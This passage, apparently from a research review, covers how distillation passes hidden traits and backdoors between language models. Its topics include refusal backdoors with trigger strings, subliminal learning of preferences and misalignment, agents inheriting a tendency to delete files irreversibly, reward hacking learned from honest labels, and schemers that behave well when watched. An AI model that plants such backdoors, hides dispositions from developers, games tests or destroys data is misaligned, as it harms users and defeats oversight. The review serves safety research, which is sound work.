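Even without a teacher, Llama and Gemma students refused about 90% of prompts that ended in "tq". The Llama teachers also refused 71% of prompts that ended in the wrong string, but their students refused only 6% of these, so the students had learned a more precise rule. In iterated amplification, 150 similar bad answers that the human missed could have the same effect, however well the team behaved otherwise.

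The Qwen student, the smallest of the three, did need the teacher. Without one, it refused about 10% of prompts ending in "tq", compared with 95% after full distillation. When trained on the teacher's text alone, it refused 62%. The gap between 10% and 62% is odd because both training sets contained the same refusals and differed only in the 2,850 clean answers. The researchers suggest that text written by a related model is easier to learn than human writing, which may leave the student more capacity to learn the few poisoned examples.

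When "tq" appeared at random points, all nine students were less selective than their teachers, but for different reasons. The Qwen students refused 16% of prompts with "tq" and 19% with other strings, so they had not learned the backdoor. The Gemma students still refused 79% of prompts with "tq", but their backdoor had become broader, with refusals for other strings rising from 14% to 26%.

In one test, three Qwen teachers learned to refuse when a prompt ended with a sentence about the current regulatory climate. When the closing sentence instead asked for something like a clear or concise answer, the teachers refused about 7% of the time and their students about 27%. A broader backdoor like this could affect ordinary users, who might end a prompt with such a request. A developer who tested only the original trigger would have found slightly fewer refusals in the students than in the teachers.

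The position of the trigger in a test prompt also affects the result. Gemma teachers trained with "tq" at the end refused 44%, 84% and 89% of prompts that contained it somewhere in the middle. Their students refused only 10 to 14% of those prompts, but 85 to 88% when "tq" came at the end. The students responded mainly to the trigger in the position where it appeared in their own training data, so testing them only with "tq" in the middle would have made the backdoor seem nearly absent.

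The number of triggered prompts also mattered. For the Qwen students, 60 prompts ending in "tq" had almost no effect, 150 produced a refusal rate of 95%, and 300 raised it to 98%. Without triggered prompts, no student in any family learned the backdoor, even though half of the loss came from the teacher's probabilities.

This result can't be compared directly with the high refusal rates that Mansurov and colleagues found after logit distillation, because *Inherited or Learned?* counts only refusals in the teacher's exact words. By that measure, all of Mansurov and colleagues' students would also have scored zero. The two studies also used different training methods and models, so their results don't settle how much a student can learn from probabilities when it never sees the trigger.

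### How clean data can strengthen a backdoor

Souly and colleagues had found that adding clean examples does little to weaken the bad ones, and Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that it can strengthen their effect. They told a teacher to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 number lists for prompts in which the user was called Michael. A student trained on these lists never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the instruction. A new student trained on the combined set answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael, and never to prompts with other names.

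Training for the same number of steps on the 5,000 lists alone produced no German, so longer training was not the reason. With twenty times as many lists for Michael, the rate of German was at most 4%. When the researchers kept the dataset at 30,000 lists and varied the share written for Michael, the rate peaked at 59% when that share was 30%, and fell to zero when it was 0% or 100%.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model, which a simplified version makes easy to follow. Suppose the student attributes a share a of the teacher's German tendency to the task of continuing numbers and a share b to the name Michael. In the lists for Michael, the task and the name always occur together, so the data require only that

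a + b = 1

Without clean lists in the training data, the model tends to learn the German tendency as part of the task, and mentioning Michael in an ordinary conversation has no effect. Clean lists have the same task but no German tendency, so the task's effect, a, must be 0. The name's effect, b, must then be 1, which makes the name a trigger.

The effect also appeared outside number lists, in a classifier of handwritten digits. After training on 500 mislabeled images with a white patch in the corner, the classifier gave the planted label to 9.8% of patched test images of other digits. Adding 9,000 correctly labeled images without the patch raised this to 60.5%. The effect required a minimum number of poisoned examples and clean data that closely resembled them. Unrelated instructions did not produce it.

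This makes some checks on distillation data less reliable. Developers who trained a student only on a suspicious batch might find nothing wrong with the batch. Greenblatt's idea of leaving out part of the data to see which behavior disappears could also mislead them, because the German answers would disappear whether they removed the clean lists or the poisoned ones.

Greenblatt also suggested labeling a suspect model's work and trusted work differently during distillation. In a similar experiment, Clarke and colleagues paired examples of reward hacking with a prompt that asked the model to do whatever passed the grading script, and paired clean answers with an ordinary assistant prompt. When every example showed reward hacking, the student gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of general questions under the grading-script prompt. When four-fifths of the data were clean, that rose to 15.7%, while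 its behavior under the ordinary prompt stayed about the same. The separate prompts confined the misbehavior, as Greenblatt hoped labels would, but the grading-script prompt became a trigger for it.

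## How traits pass through data that do not show them

A backdoor rarely passes through sampled text when its trigger is missing from the prompts, but a general preference can pass through lists of numbers alone. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a language model that it loved owls and had it continue lists such as "285, 574, 384". They trained the original model on the resulting lists, without the instruction about owls. Afterward, that model favored owls far more often. It named them over 60% of the time, against about 12% in the comparison, according to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*.

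### Number lists, code and reasoning

The experiments all follow one design. The researchers prompt or fine-tune a base model to show a trait, and this model becomes the teacher. The teacher writes data in a narrow domain, such as number lists, code or step-by-step solutions to math problems. The researchers remove everything that refers to the trait and train the base model on what is left to produce a student. They also train a comparison student on data from the base model without the trait, in case training on numbers changes preferences by itself.

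Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, repeated the subliminal learning experiment with a teacher model that favored cats, using the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B. The original model chose cats in 3.1% of 2,000 answers and the comparison student in 2.9%, while the student of the cat-favoring teacher chose them in 91.1%. Such experiments usually need tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), although several have worked with 10,000.

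Misalignment can pass from teacher to student in the same way. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher on insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned, and had it write out its reasoning on math problems. They kept only correct solutions whose reasoning looked harmless. Students trained on these solutions gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions, while students of aligned teachers did not. Students trained on a misaligned teacher's number lists also became misaligned, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

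The filters might have missed hidden references to the trait. Cloud and colleagues read many examples and asked language models to classify others, but neither method reliably revealed it. Tests on students with a different base model are stronger evidence that hidden references don't explain the effect. Lists from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed a student based on the same model but not one based on Qwen2.5. If the lists had contained a general code for "owl", Qwen2.5 should have been able to learn it too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier model. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the version published in Nature, therefore limits its claim to teachers and students whose base models are the same or "behaviourally matched".

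### A theorem about the first step

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if a student and its teacher started from the same weights, one small step of imitation can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever inputs the student trains on. The proof is easiest to follow for a student that minimizes the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's.

Let θ be the shared starting weights and f(x, θ) the model's outputs on an input x. The teacher takes one small training step on its own loss L, which is low if the model loves owls. This changes its weights by

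Δ = −η ∇L(θ)

where η is the size of the step. The change in weights also affects the teacher's outputs on other inputs, including number lists. For a small step, these outputs change by about

f(x, θ + Δ) − f(x, θ) ≈ JΔ

where J is the matrix of derivatives that gives the effect of each weight on each output. The student still has the weights θ, so JΔ is exactly the mismatch it has to correct. One gradient step on half the squared mismatch changes the student's weights by

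s ≈ α JᵀJΔ

where α is the size of the student's step. The product of the two changes shows whether they point the same way:

Δ · s ≈ α ‖JΔ‖²

A square can't be negative, so the student moves partly in the teacher's direction or, at worst, at right angles to it. The student's step changes the teacher's loss by about

∇L(θ) · s = −(1/η) Δ · s ≈ −(α/η) ‖JΔ‖²

which is never positive. To first order, then, imitating the teacher on number lists can't raise the loss that trained the teacher to love owls. It lowers that loss whenever the owl training changed the teacher's outputs on those lists.

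A model with two weights shows how this works. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the teacher and student both start with weights of 0. Suppose the trait is a high output on the input (1, 2), and training moves the teacher's weights to (0.1, 0.2). The teacher's output on (1, 2) rises from 0 to 0.5. The student is trained only on the input (1, −1), where the teacher's output is now −0.1. A gradient step that matches this output moves the student's weights to (−0.05, 0.05). The first weight has moved the wrong way, but the student's output on (1, 2) is now 0.05, a tenth of the teacher's.

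The proof uses the fact that the teacher and student start with the same weights three times. First, the mismatch equals JΔ only because the two models were identical before the teacher's training. Second, the same J describes how both models respond to a change in weights. Third, the direction that lowered the teacher's loss is guaranteed to lower that same loss for the student only if the student starts from the same weights.

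Suppose the student in the example starts with weights (−1, 0) instead. Its output on (1, −1) is −1, and training it to match the teacher's −0.1 moves its weights to (−0.55, −0.45). Its output on (1, 2) falls from −1 to −1.45. The student now matches its teacher exactly on the data but has moved further from the trait.

The theorem also guarantees nothing about a fresh network, because almost all of the network's mismatch with the teacher comes from its random starting weights, and correcting this mismatch may raise or lower the teacher's loss. The theorem doesn't rule out transfer either, because a fresh network can still learn whatever the data do express.

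Even with a shared start, the guarantee is weak. The effect can be zero. In the example, this would happen if the student saw only the input (2, −1), because the teacher's output on that input did not change. The theorem also covers only the first step, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps may not stay aligned, especially if the teacher has moved far from the shared starting point.

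In iterated amplification, the theorem comes closest to applying when a copy of A(n) writes the team's final answers and A(n+1) starts from the same pretrained model as A(n) did. Any trait A(n) acquired after pretraining is then part of Δ. If H writes the answers, the theorem doesn't apply, because the answers don't come from a network with nearby weights.

### Reading digits after training on noise

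Cloud and colleagues found the same effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, used this network to study what happens after the first training step. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. Training the teacher to classify digits also changed its extra outputs. The student learned to match only those three outputs, using only images of random noise. Over 100 runs, the student correctly classified an average of 55% of test digits, compared with about 10% for guessing.

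At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the update that would best match the extra outputs with the one that would best improve digit reading. The two pointed slightly the same way on 78% of steps, but their average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. When they removed the part of each update that helped with digits, the student matched the extra outputs just as well but read only 10% of digits correctly. The student's ability to read digits had therefore come almost entirely from a tiny bias that recurred over many steps.

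Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment and varied the starting weights. A student that started from the same weights as its teacher read 75% of digits correctly, while one that started from different weights read 9.5%, no better than guessing. Noise also worked better than real images of digits. They suggest this is because noise exercises more of the network.

### What carries the trait in language models

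In language models, much of the signal seems to come from a small share of the tokens. An early proposal was that some numbers are accidentally linked to some animals, so making one more likely does the same for the other. Schrodi and colleagues found that preferences still transferred when they trained only on tokens without such links. They traced the effect to positions where teachers with different favorite animals would write different next tokens. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that leaving these positions out of training eliminated the effect.

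This locates the signal but doesn't explain how a few digits can teach a model to love owls. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose that the student learns a steering vector. As a model reads, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list that researchers add to these activations to change the model's behavior. Blank and colleagues calculated two such vectors:

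v(teacher) = average of (activations with the trait prompt − activations with a neutral prompt)

v(student) = average of (student's activations − original model's activations)

Both averages are over number-list prompts, and both models in the second line receive the neutral prompt. As the student trained on the teacher's lists, its vector became closely aligned with the teacher's.

The researchers then tested whether these vectors caused the transfer. When they removed v(teacher) from the prompted teacher's activations, its lists lost almost all their effect on students. When they replaced the prompt with the vector, the lists still passed on the trait. Removing v(student) from a trained student eliminated more than half of its new preference. The vectors also helped predict which traits would transfer. For four of 16 animals, adding the teacher's vector never made the original model name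 the animal, and students didn't learn to prefer those animals.

On this account, the vector for loving cats makes the model talk about cats and also slightly changes which digits it picks. The filter removes any talk of cats, but the student can reproduce the choice of digits by learning the vector, which also makes it love cats. Another model would represent cats differently, so its vector would affect digits in another way. Consistent with this, steering Qwen2.5 with its own vectors made Qwen2.5's lists easier to predict, while steering another model, OLMo-3, with its own vectors made the same lists harder to predict.

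The vector also seems to affect more than a student's answers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) used a student trained on number lists to interpret prompts for an image generator. The generator then drew the student's favorite animal more often than when the original model interpreted the prompts.

Researchers still disagree about the role of steering vectors. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports that students imitate a steering vector if the researchers steered the teacher, but not if they prompted it. Blank and colleagues don't claim that the vector explains the whole effect. This matters for amplification because prompts and conversations, rather than changes in weights, shape what the copies write.

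The effect is also fragile. Most of these experiments used LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on. When Blank and colleagues or Nief and colleagues trained all the weights, animal preferences were no longer passed on. The theorem allows for this, because the effect can be too small to notice. But results with LoRA may overstate the risk for developers who train all of a model's weights.

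The trait may also appear only when prompts resemble those used in training. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on lists from a teacher that favored wolves, with Qwen's standard opening instructions in every prompt. The student named wolves in 50% of its answers when given the same instructions, but in only 13% without them, close to the original model's 9%. The standard instructions had unintentionally become something like a trigger.

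### Transfer between model families

Number lists rarely pass a trait to an unrelated model, but ordinary text can. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told teachers to feel positive about a target, such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism, and to answer briefly. The teachers answered prompts from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions on many subjects. The researchers then removed every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns for the target, and every answer in which a language model detected any positive sentiment toward it. The remaining answers looked merely concise, such as one that defined an API as "A software intermediary."

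Students from several model families still acquired the preference. After training on 20,000 answers from a Gemma-3 teacher with a preference for Ronald Reagan, Qwen3-14B named him as its favorite in 96% of answers, Llama-3.1-8B in 74% and Gemma-4-12B in 6%. With Catholicism, the corresponding rates were 12%, 40% and 38%. Students trained on answers from a teacher without the preference never named either as a favorite. So using a different base model doesn't reliably prevent transfer, and transfer can be weaker within a family than between families.

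Students trained on 5,000 answers to very open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, named Catholicism more than half the time. With 5,000 answers to prompts of medium openness, the rate stayed below 20%. Draganov and colleagues suspect that open-ended prompts let the teacher express more of its sentiment. Some of that sentiment may lie in tone and word choice that any language model can learn from, whereas the digits in a number list have no such shared meaning. If so, the two kinds of experiment differ more in what the filtered data still express than in what students can learn.

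Correct answers to science questions can also carry a disposition from one model family to another. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3-32B. One tended to accept a risk of harm to people to reach a business goal, and the other tended to avoid it. Both versions then answered the same science and technology questions. Tang and Yen trained other models on only the correct answers, then tested those models on business decisions in which someone might get hurt.

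Students of the harm-avoiding teacher chose the safer option much more often than the other students did: 59% versus 31% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 52% versus 28% for IBM's Granite-4.1-8B. The teachers differed by 31 percentage points, so most of the difference passed to the students. Transfer was weaker with teachers based on a Mistral model, and Granite students of those teachers hardly differed from one another. None of the students showed a consistent change in how often they complied with openly harmful requests.

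Tang and Yen also tested Schrodi and colleagues' account of where the signal lies. The harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers would have chosen different next tokens at about 2% of positions, often on ordinary words such as "how". Leaving these positions out of training reduced the gap between the students by 28% for Qwen2.5-7B and 64% for Granite, compared with leaving out the same number of random positions. So, at least in ordinary prose, these positions carry only part of the signal.

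### Hidden traits and the teacher's base

A shared base model still appears to help a trait pass from teacher to student when the trait is more complicated than a favorite animal. Prasanna and colleagues used 14 teachers based on Llama-3.3-70B, each with a different hidden trait, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The teachers answered ordinary chat requests, and the researchers trained students on these answers. They then asked the students questions such as what made them different from other AI assistants, and counted how often the students disclosed the trait.

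When the researchers asked most directly, students with the teacher's base disclosed the trait in 65% of answers. A student that shared only the pretrained model with the teacher, and had since been trained differently, did so in 63%. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, built from a different pretrained base, did so in 18%, but some of that gap may reflect its size, since it had only about a ninth as many parameters. These figures are the highest each student reached during training, averaged over the 14 traits. A student that can describe a trait doesn't necessarily act on it.

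The traits showed in anywhere from about 0.01% to over 80% of answers in the data. Students generally disclosed the more visible traits more often, but this may not be because they learned from the answers that showed the traits. When Prasanna and colleagues trained students on sampled text with and without those answers, disclosure rates did not differ significantly. A trait that shows more often may also affect the teacher's other answers more strongly.

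One teacher became more cheerful as a conversation went on. This trait could not appear in the data, because every training example contained only one answer. The teacher's students still disclosed the trait in over 80% of answers, sometimes in considerable detail. This is the clearest case in which removing visible misbehavior from the data would not have helped.

### More data from the same teacher

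Subliminal transfer grows with the size of the dataset, even though none of the added examples show the trait. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained students on between 1,000 and 40,000 number lists from teachers that each preferred one of 16 animals. They then measured how much each student's preference for each animal had increased, compared with a student whose teacher had no favorite. Preference for the teacher's animal increased the most in two of the 16 cases with 1,000 lists, and in 14 with 40,000.

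Students trained on small datasets often learned a trait close to the teacher's but not the same. For example, if the teacher loved tigers, its students might start to prefer lions. A developer who first trained a student on a small sample could therefore miss the trait or find a different one. Repeating the same examples was not enough to sharpen the effect. When Dong and colleagues kept the total at 60,000 training examples and varied how many were distinct, students learned the trait better from more varied data.

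They found a similar pattern with a teacher they had prompted to be evil. A comparison student gave unsafe answers to 2.0% of 300 test questions. Students of the evil teacher did so for 10.7% after training on 10,000 examples that never mentioned the trait, 23.0% after 20,000 and 33.7% after 40,000. These figures come from language models used as judges. Five human judges, voting by majority, found slightly more unsafe answers.

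Clean data from another source can weaken the effect. Draganov and colleagues found that 2,000 biased answers mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000, so the share of biased answers mattered rather than their number. Souly and colleagues had found the opposite for backdoors, where the number mattered. A likely reason is that clean answers to similar prompts train the model against a general preference, whereas clean answers to prompts without the trigger don't change how it responds to the trigger.

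### Teachers with weakened refusals

Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured something close to the retention rate r. They weakened their teachers' tendency to refuse harmful requests by subtracting a steering vector for refusal, using several strengths. The teachers then answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and the researchers trained students on the answers. Comparison students learned from the same teachers without steering. All the models then received 100 harmful requests. The retention rate is

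r = (student's rate − comparison student's rate) / (steered teacher's rate − normal teacher's rate)

where each rate is the percentage of harmful requests that the model obeyed. Without steering, the Qwen2.5-7B teacher obeyed 4% and its student 6%; for Llama-2-7B, the figures were 1% and 2%. The table gives the results with steering.

| Steering strength | Qwen teacher | Qwen student | Qwen r | Llama teacher | Llama student | Llama r |
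|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 23% | 12% | 0.32 | 14% | 1% | −0.08 |
| 0.15 | 59% | 25% | 0.35 | 45% | 5% | 0.07 |
| 0.20 | 83% | 41% | 0.44 | 94% | 25% | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 92% | 60% | 0.61 | 97% | 33% | 0.32 |

In both models, the retention rate r rose with the strength of the teacher's fault. For Llama, it stayed near zero until the teacher obeyed most harmful requests. Qwen showed no such threshold, so the results don't establish that a student would lose most of a fault that is rare to begin with. The experiment also can't give a reliable r for a rare fault, because with 100 requests a single answer changes a rate by a full percentage point. At the weakest steering, the Qwen teacher obeyed 5% of requests instead of 4%, so the calculated r of 1 rests on one request.

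### Agents that delete files

Most subliminal traits are opinions, but a preference for certain actions can also pass from teacher to student. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, trained a teacher on 150 tasks that required deleting something, such as a spam account. The teacher then carried out 400 tasks that required no deletion, such as reading files and writing reports. The researchers discarded every record that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "delete", "wipe" or "trash", and trained a student on the rest.

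*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* tested students on 100 ambiguous tasks, where they could delete something or choose a reversible action such as archiving it. When the teacher and student were both built on Llama-3.1-8B, the students chose to delete first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The rate ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across training runs. An earlier version of the paper reported a rate of 100%, but its evaluation used only 20 tasks.

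Those tests recorded only what the agent planned to do. In another test, agents could look up information before acting, and their commands took effect in a simulated system. The students irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of these trials, compared with 6.4% for the original model. Comparison students, whose teacher had trained on the same 150 tasks with reversible actions, showed that distillation itself can make an agent more destructive when it has to commit to a plan at once. This general effect disappeared when agents could investigate first, but the effect of the teacher's trait remained.

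The filter makes this result harder to interpret because it kept between 64 and 245 of the 400 records from the deletion-prone teachers, but nearly all those from the comparison teachers. The remaining records were therefore not a random sample of the teacher's work, and Dang and colleagues warn that filtering can itself leave a pattern in the dataset as a whole. The trait also passed from a Llama teacher to a Qwen student, which again suggests that the records contained more than quirks specific to one base model.

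### Honest answers from a prompt that encouraged cheating

Amplification resembles a setup where the teacher is the student's own base model with a special prompt. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout gave a model coding problems with an incorrect test case, along with a prompt that encouraged it to pass the tests even by dishonest means. A program could pass every test only by treating the incorrect case specially. The researchers kept only the solutions that didn't do this, then trained the model on those solutions and the reasoning behind them, without the prompt that had encouraged cheating. The trained model cheated more often than it had before training.

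Since the dataset had only 146 examples, the researchers could check many by hand, and they removed two or three cheats that an automatic judge had missed. They had sampled ten attempts at each problem to get honest solutions even to the tempting ones. They had also seen the same effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked an honest or a dishonest program and there was no doubt which was honest.

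Although the solutions in the final dataset were honest, the reasoning mentioned a test case in half of the examples and included a stated intention to pass the tests in 32%. Readers of *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* suggested that training had taught the model to consider cheating, and that it sometimes then did. The researchers also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had cheated often to begin with. In every model, though, cheating ended up more common than after ordinary training in which the prompt stayed in place. The researchers concluded that the effect was not purely subliminal, because different base models could learn it.

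In iterated amplification, the student also trains without the prompts that produced its data. If something in H's instructions leads the copies to think about what will satisfy a check, selecting honest answers may not keep that habit out of the student. But the student doesn't see the team's reasoning either, which might remove much of the signal. The researchers in the cheating study had not tried training on the solutions alone, so their results don't show whether it would.

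## Using distillation to remove unwanted behavior

Developers can also use distillation to remove behavior they already know about. They stop the teacher from showing it, or remove it from the teacher's answers, and then train a student on the resulting answers. The most direct test concerned abilities rather than motives. Lee and colleagues suppressed an ability in one model, distilled that model into a fresh network, and measured how hard it was to bring the ability back.

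### Suppressing an ability and then distilling

"Unlearning" methods try to make a language model forget something dangerous, such as how to produce a biological weapon. Most of them fine-tune the model until it stops showing the knowledge, but a few more steps of fine-tuning can often bring it back. As the earlier experiment with Korean showed, old weights can keep an ability that no longer appears in the outputs.

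Lee and colleagues worked with two tasks. In the first, they tried to remove Korean but keep English in a model with 100 million parameters that had learned the languages from about a billion tokens of each. In the second, they tried to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction in a model with 300 million parameters that had learned arithmetic from equations and word problems.

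They suppressed the unwanted ability with three existing methods. GradDiff trains the model to predict Korean text badly and English text well. MaxEnt trains the model to give every token about the same probability when it reads Korean. RMU pushes the model's internal activations in a random direction when the text is Korean.

Suppression worked well on the surface. MaxEnt raised the model's loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, while its loss on English only rose from 4.94 to 4.99. A loss of L corresponds to guessing among e^L equally likely tokens, so on Korean the model went from choosing among about 32 tokens to choosing among about 238,000, nearly its whole vocabulary. MaxEnt also cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to 1%, though accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from 88% to 80%. MaxEnt took 100 training steps for Korean and ten for arithmetic.

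The researchers then distilled each suppressed model into a new network of the same size. They used logit distillation on the original model's unfiltered training text, including the Korean or the multiplication problems. Suppression needed labels for less than 0.01% of this text, whereas training a new model on filtered data would have required labels for all of it.

To see how much of the ability was left, Lee and colleagues trained every model on the removed subject for 500 steps, using about 8 million tokens of Korean or 2 million of arithmetic. They tried ten learning rates and used the result from whichever restored the most ability. They compared the students with two baselines, the suppressed models and a network trained from scratch on data without the removed subject. Lee and colleagues mention in an online discussion that even the network trained from scratch reached about 50%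 accuracy on multiplication and division after this retraining, so the retraining could teach a good deal of arithmetic to a model that hadn't learned it before.

The suppressed models recovered their abilities quickly. The distilled students took much longer, and some learned barely faster than the filtered network. The weakest result came from RMU in arithmetic, where suppression had gone badly. That teacher still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems, and its accuracy on addition and subtraction had fallen to 62%. Its student relearned faster than the other students, though still more slowly than the teacher.

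### Randomizing part of the weights

A fresh network starts without the unwanted ability, but it must also learn every other ability from scratch, which takes a lot of compute. A variant that uses less compute starts the student as a damaged copy of the suppressed teacher. The student's initial weights are the mixture of old weights and noise described earlier, in which a higher α means more damage. Distillation then repairs the copy until it recovers 95% of the teacher's performance on the abilities worth keeping, or has seen all the training text once.

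Lee and colleagues measured the benefit as

robustness = (P(variant) − P(suppressed)) / (P(filtered) − P(suppressed))

where P is performance on the removed subject after the attack. A score of 0 means that the variant is as easy to retrain as the suppressed model, and a score of 1 means that it is as hard to retrain as the filtered network. If, for example, the attack brought a suppressed model to 90% accuracy, the filtered network to 50% and the variant to 70%, the variant would score 0.5.

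Damaging the weights more increased robustness but required more computation. For Korean, the relationship was roughly linear, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. Arithmetic needed an α of at least 0.55. At the strongest settings, the variant was as hard to retrain as the filtered network and used 60 to 80% as much computation. How far the researchers shrank the old weights mattered more than how much noise they mixed in.

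In the online discussion, one researcher found these results underwhelming. He had hoped that 1% of the original training computation would give nearly full robustness, but reaching a robustness score of 0.5 took about 30%. Lee and colleagues replied that developers often distill their models anyway to make them cheaper to run, so suppressing an ability beforehand adds little computation.

The variant clearly beat other unlearning methods on the two small tasks, including methods designed to resist retraining. It did less well when the researchers tried to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security from Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with 2 billion parameters. The knowledge became harder to restore, but other methods achieved a similar balance of robustness and general ability. At α = 0.25, the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 55% to 49%. At α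 = 0.6 it was 25%, the score expected from random guessing among four options. Lee and colleagues attribute this to a lack of distillation data, since they used only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's original training. A company with the full training data might do better, but nobody has yet shown that the method works well on a large model.

### An ability is not a disposition

The experiments support one part of the argument that distillation leaves misbehavior behind. A suppressed model has machinery for Korean that doesn't help predict its outputs. Training a fresh network only to predict those outputs doesn't reward building this machinery, and the network's slow relearning of Korean suggests that it didn't build it.

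But half of the distillation text was Korean, and the teacher's probabilities on that half were almost uniform. The student was therefore trained to make near-uniform predictions on the inputs where the ability would have shown. Lee and colleagues could arrange this because they knew what they wanted to remove. Developers who distill a team with a rare, unknown fault don't know which inputs to include or which behavior to suppress.

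Suppression also has to change the probabilities the teacher gives to words, because these can reveal an ability even on harmless text. In a preliminary test, the researchers suppressed a small model's ability to write stories with trees in them and then distilled it, but the student was easy to retrain. They illustrate the problem with a company that has data centers in two cities, one of which is secret. In a harmless sentence about the public one, a teacher that knows about both gives both cities' names a high probability at the point where the name appears, and the student learns the secret from those probabilities.

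Even if distillation removed abilities completely, that would not show that it removes dispositions, because a disposition may take much less training to learn. Korean requires thousands of words and a grammar that English text doesn't teach, which is too much for a student that has never needed them to learn in 500 steps of training. Willingness to deceive requires much less. A student that has learned to plan, write persuasively and predict what a reviewer will check already has nearly everything a deceptive model uses. It lacks only a goal, and if goals are as simple as Hubinger's argument about description length assumes, a small amount of training could supply one.

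Developers can also check much more easily whether suppression has worked on an ability than on scheming. They can test whether a model still understands Korean by giving it Korean text, but a model that has learned to hide its scheming looks the same as one that no longer schemes.

Removing abilities could still make a bad disposition less dangerous. Lee and colleagues suggest removing knowledge of how developers monitor AI systems, how data centers protect model weights, or how a model could modify itself. A model might work some of this out again, but they expect that to take more visible reasoning, making it easier to notice. Details such as one site's security arrangements would be hard to reconstruct by reasoning alone.

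### Removing a backdoor from a copy

Distillation does much less when the student starts as an exact copy of its teacher. In *BeDKD*, Wu, Wen and colleagues (2025) planted six kinds of backdoor in text classifiers and then tried to remove them. The triggers ranged from rare words to a particular sentence structure or writing style. The classifiers were versions of BERT, a small language model, and one task was to decide whether a film review was positive. On that task, the triggers produced the attacker's label 96% of the time on average before distillation, and 93% of the time after ordinary distillation on clean reviews. A copy already agrees with its teacher on clean reviews, so distilling on them changes it very little.

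Wu and colleagues therefore looked for reviews in the training data that contained the trigger. They trained a copy of the poisoned model on a few clean reviews with deliberately wrong labels, while an additional loss kept its internal states close to the original's. This made the copy worse at classifying ordinary reviews but left the backdoor mostly intact. If the copy and the original still classified a review the same way, it probably contained the trigger.

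A second copy then became the repaired model. On clean reviews, it minimized

L = λ L(label) + (1 − λ) L(imitation)

where L(label) measures its errors on the labels and L(imitation) its mismatch with the poisoned teacher. On the reviews with suspected triggers, the researchers reversed the sign of L, which drove the student away from the teacher's answers. They alternated between the two kinds of training. With 320 clean reviews per class and 32 poisoned ones, the triggers' average success rate fell to 1.8%, and accuracy on clean reviews stayed at about 90%. On two other datasets, the rate fell from 98% to 1.3% and from 99% to 0.8%.

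The method depends on having examples of the misbehavior. Wu and colleagues had the training data that created the backdoor, and at least 5% of it was poisoned in every test. Developers might get similar examples by searching a large record of a team's answers for failures, but they couldn't use the method on a fault that had never appeared in any record.

### Training where good and bad behavior coincide

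Training sometimes changes a model's behavior in situations it doesn't cover. Xu, Westover, Hebbar and colleagues, in *How do LLMs generalize when we do training that is intuitively compatible...*, trained models only on prompts where an initial behavior and an alternative behavior lead to the same answer, then tested them on prompts where the two differ. For example, a policy of refusing only harmful questions and a policy of never refusing give the same answers to ordinary questions. Training on those answers rewards neither policy over the other, so any switch between them must come from how the model generalizes.

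This resembles the problem of a schemer that behaves well whenever developers are watching. Developers can train it only on situations where it already behaves well, but they want it to behave well elsewhere too. Xu and colleagues mostly used a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. In their main experiments, they told the model what to do in the prompt instead of planting a behavior in it, and tested whether training would make it disregard the prompt.

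The trained behavior often carried over to prompts that asked for something else. In one setting, the model was trained to answer in English on prompts with a tag asking for English. After training, it answered in English even when the tag asked for Spanish. In another, the training prompts asked for correct solutions to math problems, and the test prompts told the model to play a careless student and make at least one mistake. The trained model still solved the problems correctly. If a model's deliberate underperformance on tests were as easy to override, developers could train it away without ever finding an example of it.

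The researchers compared three sources of training signal. In self-distillation, the model trains on its own answers to the training prompts. In reinforcement learning, it trains on rewards for its answers, and the researchers tried two reward schemes. In imitation, it trains on the answers of another model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. All three could cause the switch, but imitation did so most often. Subliminal transfer doesn't explain this, because the imitated model also followed the instructions in the test prompts, so the student ended up with a behavior that neither model had shown before.

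### Flags, variety and wording

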